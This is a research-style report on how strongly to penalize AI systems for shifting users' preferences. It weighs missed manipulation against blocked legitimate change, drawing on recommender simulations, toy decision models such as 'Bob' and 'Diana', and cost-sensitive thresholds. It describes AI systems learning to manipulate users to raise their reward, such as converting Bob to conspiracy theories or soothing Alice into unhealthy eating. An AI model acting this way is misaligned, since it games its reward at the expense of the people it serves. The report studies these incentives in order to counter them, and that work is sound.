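# How Strongly to Penalize AI Influence on Preferences: Missed Manipulation Against Blocked Legitimate Change

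## What the penalty is meant to stop, and the two ways it can be wrong

People's preferences change over time, and AI systems now cause some of the change. A recommender system, which picks the posts and videos in a feed, affects what its users come to enjoy, and a chatbot that someone consults every evening may affect much more. One proposed safeguard is an influence penalty, a deduction from the system's training reward that grows with the predicted change in what its users want. The size of the penalty is hard to choose because a small one may not prevent manipulation, while a large one also discourages changes that people would be right to welcome, such as those that come from a good teacher, therapy or losing an argument.

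This report uses the broad definition of "preference" from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which covers any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking, so values and habits both count. A preference shift is any change in a preference over time, whatever its cause.

### Why it pays to change the user

An AI system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for how satisfied its users will be later. The assistant can earn the same reward by getting better at giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later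 request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than pressing her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up content.

A toy model by the same researchers illustrates the incentive. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every further exposure at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, the second exposure cancels the loss and each later one adds a net gain. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore always convert him, even though the original Bob would never have wanted it. A shorter planning horizon would spare Bob but make other things worse. For example, clickbait gains attention immediately and loses trust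 later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always picks it.

A recommender system can perform better with some users than with others for more mundane reasons. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that a platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes can produce more engagement than weak ones. Standard engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize the change in preferences itself, so a system could overwrite somebody's preferences completely and still score well as long as the person kept clicking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats this now-standard argument as a reason to stop treating users' preferences as fixed.

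Judging everything by the user's initial preferences also goes wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show. Their third character, Charlie, uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them himself. And if the developer measures Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will pull him back whenever he drifts away from those beliefs. So the designer needs a looser rule that lets preferences change but penalizes the system for changing them.

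### A price on distance

The generic remedy keeps the original reward and subtracts a charge for influence. Training then looks for the policy π (the system's rule for choosing what to do) that maximizes

V(π) − λ · D(π, π₀)

V is the value the system delivers, measured however the developer chooses, such as by engagement, satisfaction or test scores. D is the predicted distance between the preferences users would have under π and those they would have under a baseline policy π₀. To predict either set of preferences, the developer needs a preference-dynamics model, which forecasts how a person's preferences will change with or without the system. The penalty strength λ sets how much value is subtracted for each unit of distance, so at λ = 0 influence is not penalized.

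Formal work often uses an inaction policy as the baseline, meaning that the system does nothing. The 2022 recommender study, which ran on simulated users, took two others: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop on a diet of random recommendations. Its objective is a weighted sum that rearranges into the form above. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, measure the distance between the average preference state at each step under the system and under the baseline, and add up the steps. They cap the total instead of charging for it, but the quantity is the same kind of thing. (Averages can mislead here. A system that was equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes might score a distance of zero.)

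D measures only how far preferences move from the baseline, so it takes the same value for a shift of a given size whether the system lied or taught. Suppose a piece of flattery and a good lesson each add 3 units of value and each move the user's preferences by 2. The system does both if λ is below 1.5 and neither if λ is above it, so no setting gives the user the lesson without the flattery. If the flattery moves the user by only 1, stopping it takes a λ above 3, but the penalty already blocks the lesson once λ passes 1.5. The penalty can sort the two correctly only when manipulation moves people further per unit of value than legitimate influence does, and there is no general reason to expect that.

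A better measure of distance does not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues kept the mathematics of the Bob example, changed the story, and got influence that looks desirable. They conclude that a situation's formal structure may sometimes not determine which objective is right. In the 2022 study, designers list some shifts they trust and penalize departures from them. Because no such list is complete, they expect to penalize some harmless systems too.

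### Manipulation and legitimate change

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason and decide. Legitimate change is a shift in preferences through a process that respects the person's reasoning and choice, such as learning or open argument. Both definitions depend on the process, not on whether the person ends up better off.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define the first of these for language model outputs. An output is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences and to degrade their decision-making. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also require intent and concealment.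 They define manipulation as influence that intentionally and covertly exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions.

The secrecy condition has well-known counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry by Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people call manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them. Susser and colleagues answer that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment, which seems implausible for nagging. Noggle's entry also raises an equally serious objection to the opposite approach. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, as subliminal advertising is popularly said to do, then hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. The wording "bypassing or subverting" is meant to cover both everyday manipulation and the kind that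 bypasses reasoning. It also drops the requirement of intention, which matters for trained systems. The system that converts Bob can do so without intending to, given only a reward and a three-step horizon.

Four neighboring kinds of influence need telling apart from manipulation:

- Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the other person can weigh. El-Sayed and colleagues add that the person has to be able to follow them. Burying a layman in jargon does not count.
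- Coercion narrows someone's options until only one is sensible. It does this openly, since a threat works only on a person who knows about it.
- Deception plants a false belief. Both El-Sayed and Susser treat it as one species of manipulation. In Susser's example, someone gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother. The partner reasons perfectly well from a false premise.
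- Nudging rearranges the setting of a choice without removing any options, and it may or may not manipulate. Susser and colleagues clear the nutrition label, which helps people think, and suspect the cafeteria that puts salad at eye level, which works best on people who don't notice.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, using two further ideas. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a man may have racist instincts and wish he didn't. Preference-change preferences are preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone might be glad to become a keen runner but object to being made one by hypnosis. A change can therefore give a person the preferences they want and still be illegitimate because of how it came about.

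Some preference changes fit neither definition. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risk. These shifts are arbitrary and involve neither manipulation nor learning.

### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the damage manipulation does to a person's decision-making, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that builds on this work, holds that manipulation always involves process harm, but causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. But *Autonomy and online manipulation*,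 a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to demonstrate a loss of autonomy case by case.

The process and outcome standards often agree, but not always. An assistant can give a user honest, well-supported reasons to eat better, and the user can still develop an eating disorder, which is a terrible outcome from a sound process. Advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. The cafeteria is the reverse case. Its customers eat more salad without knowing why, and Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit might justify the manipulation. A regulator has to choose one standard or combine them. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act relies mainly on outcomes, since it forbids manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, a test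 the cafeteria would easily pass.

Much real influence also mixes legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. If the client takes up running, it may be impossible to tell whether the evidence or the shaming persuaded him.

A penalty on distance applies neither standard. The system is penalized for how far the new dieter's preferences move, regardless of whether the advice was honest or the diet did any good. Experiments on people have the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues measure how much participants' beliefs and behavior change after talking to a model. They call the result persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because the change may come from sound arguments or manipulative ones.

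### A tutor, a therapist and a feed

An AI tutor takes on a bored pupil, and a year later the pupil loves mathematics. Few people would object, even though the change did not come from rational persuasion. Franklin and colleagues suggest a likelier explanation, which is that people tend to prefer activities that come easily to them, so liking grows with skill. If we counted every influence except persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and condemned all manipulation, we would have to condemn the tutor too. In his entry, Noggle calls the general conclusion radical and doubts that many people would accept it. He is surely right, and legitimate change therefore has to include learning by doing.

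The entry quotes a test from the philosopher Alan Strudler that helps distinguish this tutor from a bad one. Strudler counts influence as manipulative if it has its effect only because the target is unaware of how it works. The pupil could learn exactly how the interest grew and lose none of it. If an app had produced the same enthusiasm with invented praise, the enthusiasm might not last once the pupil found out.

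The penalty in this case depends on the baseline. Compared with no tutoring at all, the pupil has moved a long way and the penalty is large. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education a human tutor may be the better comparison, and against a good human tutor the distance for the same pupil could be close to zero. Choosing that baseline builds in the judgment that this sort of change is acceptable.

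A therapy chatbot is meant to change how a client sees himself. Carroll and colleagues name therapy chatbots and educational assistants as systems whose main value may lie in changing people for the better. The client asked for this change, so he has the right kind of preference-change preference. But he asked before he knew what he would become. If he later says he is glad of the treatment, the treatment will have shaped that judgment, and Bob would also say he was glad.

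The method does not readily settle the case either. A therapist may tell a client that his view of himself is distorted, and a manipulator could use the same words to make someone doubt her own judgment and rely on his, a tactic described in Noggle's entry. The change is legitimate if the statement is true, the client can check it against his own life, and he comes out more able to judge for himself rather than more dependent on the chatbot. Such a change may be very large. An inaction baseline handles it badly because it compares the client's new preferences with those he would have if his illness went untreated. Kanwal and Tran concede this problem in cases where existing preferences already involve serious harm, such as addiction.

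Suppose a news feed shows a user accurate articles, and over two years he becomes much more partisan. Each article, taken alone, could pass as rational persuasion. If there is a problem, it is in how the articles were selected. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a system can alter the setting in which someone makes a choice. They describe an assistant that learns a user doubts human-caused climate change and then shows him less that contradicts this view. In his entry, Noggle raises the worry that choosing what to present can be manipulative even when the content is plain information.

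This is the least settled of the three cases. If the user had read the same articles in a magazine with an open political line, most people would call the result legitimate, whatever they thought of his new opinions, because he would have known what the selection was for. But the feed selected each article for its effect on his engagement, and he could not see what it left out. His picture of the evidence is wrong even though each article is accurate. That is close enough to misrepresenting information that the case belongs under manipulation, though Susser and colleagues might hesitate to call it that because no one intended this effect.

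Of the three, the feed probably changes preferences the least in a month. Over a short training horizon with an inaction baseline, the penalty would be largest for the tutor and the therapist.

### Four outcomes, two of them hard to see

Crossing the two kinds of change with the two things a penalty can do gives four outcomes.

| | The penalty prevents or discourages it | The penalty lets it through |
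|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | Manipulation stopped | Missed manipulation (false negative) |
| **Legitimate change** | Blocked legitimate change (false positive) | Legitimate change allowed |

The vocabulary comes from diagnostic tests and fits imperfectly. A test classifies individual cases, while a penalty acts earlier, on what the system learns to do. Blocked legitimate change therefore usually looks like a tutor that sticks to drills, or a chatbot that agrees pleasantly and changes the subject, rather than a refusal. Errors also come in degrees. A stronger penalty may weaken a manipulative habit without removing it, and may likewise reduce good advice without eliminating it.

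Missed manipulation is hard to observe because the victim may be happy. Alice is satisfied, and Bob, now converted, would vote for more of the same. Susser and colleagues remark that people learn of manipulation only afterwards, if at all. Satisfaction surveys therefore give little protection, and they can do harm when developers train on them, because a system that influences people can also lead them to approve afterwards.

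Blocked legitimate change is hidden in a different way, because the people affected don't know what they have lost. The pupil who stays bored by mathematics does not miss it, and Charlie, still attached to his old patterns of thought, has no complaint about a chatbot that never questioned them. A developer could measure part of the loss by giving some users a lightly penalized system and others a heavily penalized one, then comparing what the two groups want a year later. This would show how much change the heavier penalty prevented, but not how much of that change was legitimate.

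Missed manipulation is somewhat easier to detect than blocked legitimate change. Someone who reads the transcripts can look for flattery, false claims or threats even if the user noticed nothing, but there is no transcript of a conversation that the penalty prevented. A developer who learns only from complaints and audits will therefore hear more about missed manipulation than about blocked legitimate change, regardless of how common each is.

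Even a full record of someone's choices may not be enough to assign the label. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in factors such as years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and number of dependent children. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. Although nobody was trying to persuade them, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

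Just under half of the 404 participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they think, moving from a complicated rule to a simpler one they believe in. An AI system ought to ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues report that they could not tell which explanation applied to a given individual, even with repeated measurements, and they regard this as a basic limit on learning preferences from choices alone.

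The study's participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions, and two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to fall in love with mathematics. Still, the study raises doubts about a penalty that depends on predicting preferences. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, and for one such method the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among participants whose answers and decision rules both kept shifting than among those who were stable on both. A preference-dynamics model may well be least accurate for people whose preferences are changing, who are the people the penalty is about.

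Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. That should help separate fatigue from reflection, since a tired participant may have little to say. It will help less with manipulation, because Bob could give reasons at length after his conversion.

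## What happens as the penalty rises from nothing to a ban

Carroll and colleagues introduced the influence penalty in 2022 and tested it on simulated users of a recommender system. They trained some systems with the penalty and some without, then compared what the users came to want. Their results still seem to be the best data on a penalty's harms and what it prevents, although they cover only one penalty strength.

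### The simulated users and the two baselines

The simulation represents each user's preferences and each piece of content as points on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between their two points, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite points. At each step, the system offers a mix of content and the user picks an item from it, with a bias toward items close to their own preferences.

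The users' tastes then shift according to a model the researchers adapted from economics. In it, people drift toward convenient preferences, the ones they expect to be able to satisfy, while still giving weight to what they like now. The simulated users base this expectation on the current feed and exaggerate whatever is most common in it. A system can therefore pull users toward a taste by filling the feed with content that matches it.

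Users start near 130 degrees on the circle. They choose more predictably around 80 degrees, and even more so around 270 degrees, which makes them easier to engage. A system that plans ahead gains by moving users to 270 degrees, and the unpenalized system did. The researchers created this incentive on purpose, and they note that real platforms may not always have it.

The researchers call both of their baselines safe. The first is the user's initial preferences. They describe it as very crude, since people's tastes change anyway, and a system trained on it alone would try to keep everyone as they were. The second is how a user's tastes change under random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts". Ideally, they would have used the changes in someone who could survey all available content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person,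 so they used random recommendations instead. These aren't chosen to push users in any direction, but they still change users' tastes. In the simulation, users who received random recommendations drifted toward 80 degrees, away from where the engagement-seeking systems took them.

To measure distance, the researchers take the items that a user picked and score them twice, once by the user's current preferences and once by the baseline preferences. The difference is the distance. Write V for engagement judged by current preferences, V₁ for the same items judged by initial preferences, and V₂ for the same items judged by the natural ones. With penalty strengths ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

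V − ν₁(V − V₁) − ν₂(V − V₂) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)V + ν₁V₁ + ν₂V₂

Dividing by the first bracket gives V + ν₁′V₁ + ν₂′V₂, the version the researchers trained on. The main experiments set both ν₁′ and ν₂′ to 1, so each distance has a penalty strength of one third.

At the top of the range, where ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, V drops out, and the system earns nothing directly for pleasing users as they are now. Their current tastes still affect its training, because they shape which items users pick. The system still makes recommendations, but it is rewarded for suiting the tastes users used to have, or the tastes they would have developed if they had been shown random items.

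### One point on the curve

The researchers averaged the following values over 1,000 runs, using exact knowledge of how users change. A short-sighted system optimizes only for the next step, while a long-term one plans ahead.

| System | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
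| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement and scored worst against both baselines. The penalty cut its engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Its value rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by natural drift.

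Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is almost 30 percent, which few platforms would consider slight. The penalized system was trained on the total, so the rise in that total mainly shows that the training worked. Plots of where the users ended up are better evidence, and they show the penalized system keeping people closer to both baselines.

At this weighting the penalty may already be too strong. The items users picked were worth 5.28 by their preferences at the time and 6.21 by their initial preferences, so by this measure the system was serving their old tastes better than their present ones. The distance from the initial preferences is therefore −0.93, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

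These results give one strength and not a curve. The paper's appendix on training sets out the algebra and the training steps but doesn't vary the weights. Some of the curve follows from logic alone. If a system really maximizes the weighted total, then raising both weights together can never raise engagement and can never lower the combined value by the two baselines. (The short-sighted systems break this pattern, since the penalty raised their engagement, but they don't maximize anything beyond the next step.)

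The figures also suggest that a lighter penalty, such as a weight of 0.3, would have ruled out the unpenalized behavior and might have kept more of the engagement. Compared with the unpenalized long-term system, the penalized one loses 2.21 of engagement and gains 11.95 by the two baselines together, so it scores better once both weights exceed about 0.18.

The simulation cannot measure how much legitimate change a stronger penalty would block, because its users never change their preferences by learning something or being persuaded by an argument. Their preferences only drift toward whatever is convenient, so the only loss the results can show is lower engagement.

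### When the model of the user is wrong

A real developer would not know exactly how users change, so the researchers also trained a preference-dynamics model on 7,500 simulated interaction histories and used it to score the same systems. The model overestimated the total for the unpenalized long-term system (8.91, compared with a true total of 6.33) and slightly underestimated the total for the penalized one (14.87, compared with 16.05).

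The effect on the penalty is larger than those totals suggest. For the unpenalized system, the true distances from the two baselines add up to 16.15, while the model's estimates add up to 7.83. A penalty based on those estimates would have had less than half its nominal strength for this system. The histories came largely from recommenders that chose content at random, which may be why the model underestimated a system that pushed users steadily in one direction. If so, such a model will tend to miss manipulation where it is most severe.

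The researchers then trained new systems entirely inside a simulation run by the learned model. The unpenalized system's estimated total was 7.17, but its true total was 3.36. Judged by natural drift, the estimate was +1.48 and the true figure was −1.83, so the estimate had the wrong sign.

The penalty still worked. The system trained with a penalty in the flawed simulation had a true total of 15.52, close to the 16.05 from training with exact knowledge, and the model always ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Unlike on a real platform, the model was given the rule for how users choose items based on their tastes, and the random baseline feed closely resembled its training data.

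### The price of leaving Bob alone

The two ends of the range are easier to study in a formal model. Carroll and colleagues studied them in 2024 with an extension of the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The ordinary version has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores each step. The extension, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, each with its own reward function. An action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world.

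Any θ can score any step, even one at which the person has a different θ. For example, Bob has an opinion, before his conversion, about what the system should do if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The designer therefore has to decide which scores to add up. The researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every θ the person could reach. They say a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence of θs from what they would be under the inaction policy.

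Bob's case comes down to four numbers:

| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from unconverted Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Score from converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 at the first step and +100 at each of the remaining H − 1, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20 and showing him conspiracy theories totals 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800, so the system shows him conspiracy theories.

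The penalty subtracts λ from the system's reward for each step that Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist, so converting him earns 100(H − 2) − λ(H − 1) over H steps. With three steps, any λ above 35 makes converting Bob worse than leaving him alone. With ten steps, λ must exceed about 78. A λ of 90 is enough however far ahead the system plans, because it cancels the difference between the 100 per step that Bob yields once converted and the 10 per step that he yields otherwise.

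The 2024 paper contains a similar theorem about a person with two possible cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person yields a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged one, an unpenalized system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. Bob's conversion is reversible, but the same comparison determines whether an unpenalized system converts him.

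The more enthusiastic the system can make its victim, the higher the penalty must be. If converted Bob were a fanatic who scored each exposure at +1,000, λ would have to be 990 to protect him at every horizon. A developer who sets λ based on mild changes of taste will set it too low for changes that produce fanatics.

This result depends on Bob's scores, and one might object that they were chosen to produce it. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first exposure far below −100, and lower still when many years are at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme forever. They also point out that adding scores from different selves assumes a shared scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. A penalty on influence has the same problem, because λ has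 to be in the same units as the scores.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Instead of penalizing influence, a designer can change which version of a person's preferences is used to score outcomes, or forbid influence. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives on a handful of toy cases. Besides Bob's, the most useful case is Derek's, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one.

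| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob, starting unconverted | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Converted, if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
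| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with all influence forbidden | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
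| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

At full strength, the 2022 penalty becomes either initial reward or natural shifts reward, depending on the baseline. Both protect Bob but fail Derek. Derek's initial preferences give poetry a high score, so a system that trains on those scores will make him a poet and keep him one. His actual preferences still change when the ones used for scoring are fixed, and by his new preferences each step as a poet scores −10.

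Optimizing initial reward can also lock people into the preferences they start with, as it does when a system first interacts with Bob after his conversion. Retraining on newly collected preferences may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more of the same.

The researchers give a more innocent example from a cooking game in which a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person cares about the score and likes delivering finished plates, but doing any task makes them like that task more. They wander across the kitchen and think of picking up an onion on the way back, which would improve the team's score. A robot that maximizes the person's initial preferences has a reason to block them, because they may come to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer plates. The robot would therefore prevent learning by doing, an ordinary kind of legitimate change, to preserve the person's initial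 tastes.

### A ban, and a veto for every self

Constrained real-time reward bans influence on preferences outright. The system may do whatever pleases the person at each step, as long as every course their preferences could take remains exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Kanwal and Tran propose an influence budget, a fixed cap that is nearly equivalent to this ban when set to zero.

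In principle, a ban still allows useful work that changes nobody's preferences. But in all five worked examples for which the researchers list optimal policies, the policy they list under the ban is inaction. This is partly an artifact of the toy examples, where the system has only two or three actions and all of them except inaction change the person. Real systems have many more options, but the problem is probably worse for them. According to the 2022 paper, any recommender will have some influence on preferences, and a rule that allows none leaves it very little to do.

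A ban also depends on what counts as inaction. A feed has to show something, so in practice banning influence means banning departures from the designer's chosen default. In an example about clickbait, the researchers treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A ban also prevents the system from helping anyone do better than the default, even when their preferences would develop badly under it.

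ParetoUD, the objective with a veto for every self, takes another route. It permits influence, but only if every self the person could become would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total reward θ expects from policy π, and π₀ is inaction. The researchers call a policy that passes this test unambiguously desirable. ParetoUD then discards any passing policy if another is better for at least one self and no worse for the rest.

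For Bob, this rules out everything except leaving him alone. Over ten steps, unconverted Bob gives inaction a score of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories even once lowers the score to −10, and his objection alone is enough to block it. Converted Bob would give inaction −1,000, but no number of objections to inaction can make the system act, because the test only rejects policies that are worse than inaction, and inaction cannot be worse than itself.

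ParetoUD permits action in only one of the five worked examples. In it, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. ParetoUD permits this because each of his possible selves thinks two units are better than one. Afterwards, he scores his days at −5 instead of −1, because he is worried and still missing his target. The researchers concede that the example is somewhat implausible and mark the outcome as hard to assess.

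Under the definitions used here, frightening someone into drinking more looks a lot like manipulation. Yet the strictest of the eight objectives can block nearly everything a system might do and still allow such a scare tactic, because it depends on what each self thinks of the outcome and not on how the change came about.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she's tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge energizes her, and then she scores further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

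Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and her preferences change by the same rules, so a given penalty has the same effect in both cases. A λ of 90 protects Bob at every horizon but also keeps Diana on the couch at every horizon. With any smaller λ, a system that plans far enough ahead will both get Diana moving and convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues make this a general argument by considering a system that could encounter either situation. If the right thing is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no rule based only on states, actions and rewards can get both cases right, because the two are identical in those respects. A designer can write a separate rule for each of two toy cases, but a social media feed needs one rule that covers countless such cases, about hobbies, holidays and political parties.

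Diana's case is an imperfect example for this argument because she may really want to be left alone, and the researchers say that nudging her risks paternalism. In their table of verdicts, leaving her alone is roughly acceptable and nudging her is hard to assess. A better example is a child who is afraid of water and, a month later, loves to swim. That case could have the same four numbers, and most parents would think the swimming teacher had done well.

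A stronger reply is that the description is incomplete, and that the designer should add the difference between Bob and Diana to the model if it matters. The researchers accept that their result depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from real people and express it as rewards. They are probably right about rewards. But much of what separates the two stories is how the influence works, for instance whether the content is true and whether the person can see what the system is doing. A developer could record some of that without asking Bob or Diana to score anything, and a penalty that used this information could treat the two differently.

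### The charge of triviality

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the strictest criterion, ParetoUD. They argue that in most real situations, following it would probably mean doing nothing, so requiring only robustness makes alignment trivial.

Logically, this goes slightly too far. Inaction always meets the first condition, but it fails the second whenever some self would gain from another policy and no self would lose, as with the man and the water. The practical point still holds, because people could become many different selves, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them objects.

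Carroll and colleagues concede that the criterion is very conservative, but reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build it. That seems right for a system whose main options are to convert Bob or leave him alone. It is much less convincing for a therapy chatbot. While ill, a client may reject a treatment that every later version of him would be grateful for, and his veto would count against a good chatbot as much as against a bad one.

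The researchers conclude that designers must trade off between building conservative systems, which may end up favoring inaction, and making hard judgments, possibly wrong ones, about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### No tests at several strengths

An obvious experiment is to train the same system at five or six penalty strengths and count the cases of missed manipulation and blocked legitimate change at each. No study since 2025 appears to have done this for recommenders or language models.

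In the closest work on recommenders, users control the influence themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone who notices that a feed is changing his opinions. If he clicks on everything, his opinion settles at a weighted average of where it started and where the recommendations are. If he steadily clicks less, it returns to where it started. He can also set a limit on how far he is willing to drift and keep clicking at a moderate rate without exceeding it.

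*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends who influence one another, and the user does worse. A user who clicks less to limit his drift eventually stops clicking altogether and loses all the long-run benefit of the content. His opinion still drifts a little, presumably because his friends' opinions keep reaching him. Both papers use mathematical models with no real users, and neither adds a penalty to the system's own objective.

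*BeliefShift* (2026) tests how well seven language models keep track of a user's beliefs over many sessions. Models built for strong personalization, such as GPT-4o, followed genuine changes of mind but also drifted without evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift but missed genuine changes. These models are old, and the benchmark measures how well a model tracks its user's beliefs, not how it influences them. Still, the pattern resembles the two errors of an influence penalty. The paper suggests, but does not test, training models with a penalty for drift without evidence and a reward for revision that follows evidence. Such a penalty would at least depend on something other than distance.

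Such sweeps are feasible. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate language models with different penalties for wrong answers, and the share of questions they answered with "I don't know" varied by 34 percentage points between models. For a single model trained with the penalty stated in its prompt, the share varied by only 8 points. If influence penalties work the same way, a developer who wants several penalty strengths will have to train several models. With simulated users, this would take little time, since each training run in the 2022 study took less than half an hour on a laptop.

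## Turning the costs of the two errors into a penalty strength

A developer who trained a system at several penalty strengths would get a pair of error rates for each one. Choosing between these pairs depends on how bad each error is. The cost ratio, k, is the harm of one missed manipulation divided by the harm of one blocked legitimate change. At k = 9, missing one manipulation is as bad as blocking nine legitimate changes.

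### Blocking a single influence

The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision about one influence, meaning one thing the system could do that would shift a user's preferences. Let q be the probability that the influence is manipulative, and count the harm of one blocked legitimate change as 1. Letting the influence through has an expected harm of qk, and blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − q. Blocking does less harm when qk > 1 − q, which rearranges to

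q > 1/(1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the system should block anything more than 50% likely to be manipulative. If a missed manipulation is nine times as bad as a blocked legitimate change, k is 9 and the threshold falls to 10%. At k = 99, it falls to 1%. If a blocked legitimate change is three times as bad as a missed manipulation, k is one third and the threshold is 75%.

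Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general form of this rule for machine classifiers. It can be right to block an influence that is probably legitimate, just as a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably honest. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it exceeds about 4%.

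Influences also differ in their stakes. Talking someone into another brand of soap does less harm than talking them out of their savings, so k is higher for the savings. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) mentions setting a separate threshold for each case. A training penalty with a single λ can't vary by case, although a developer could set different strengths for different topics.

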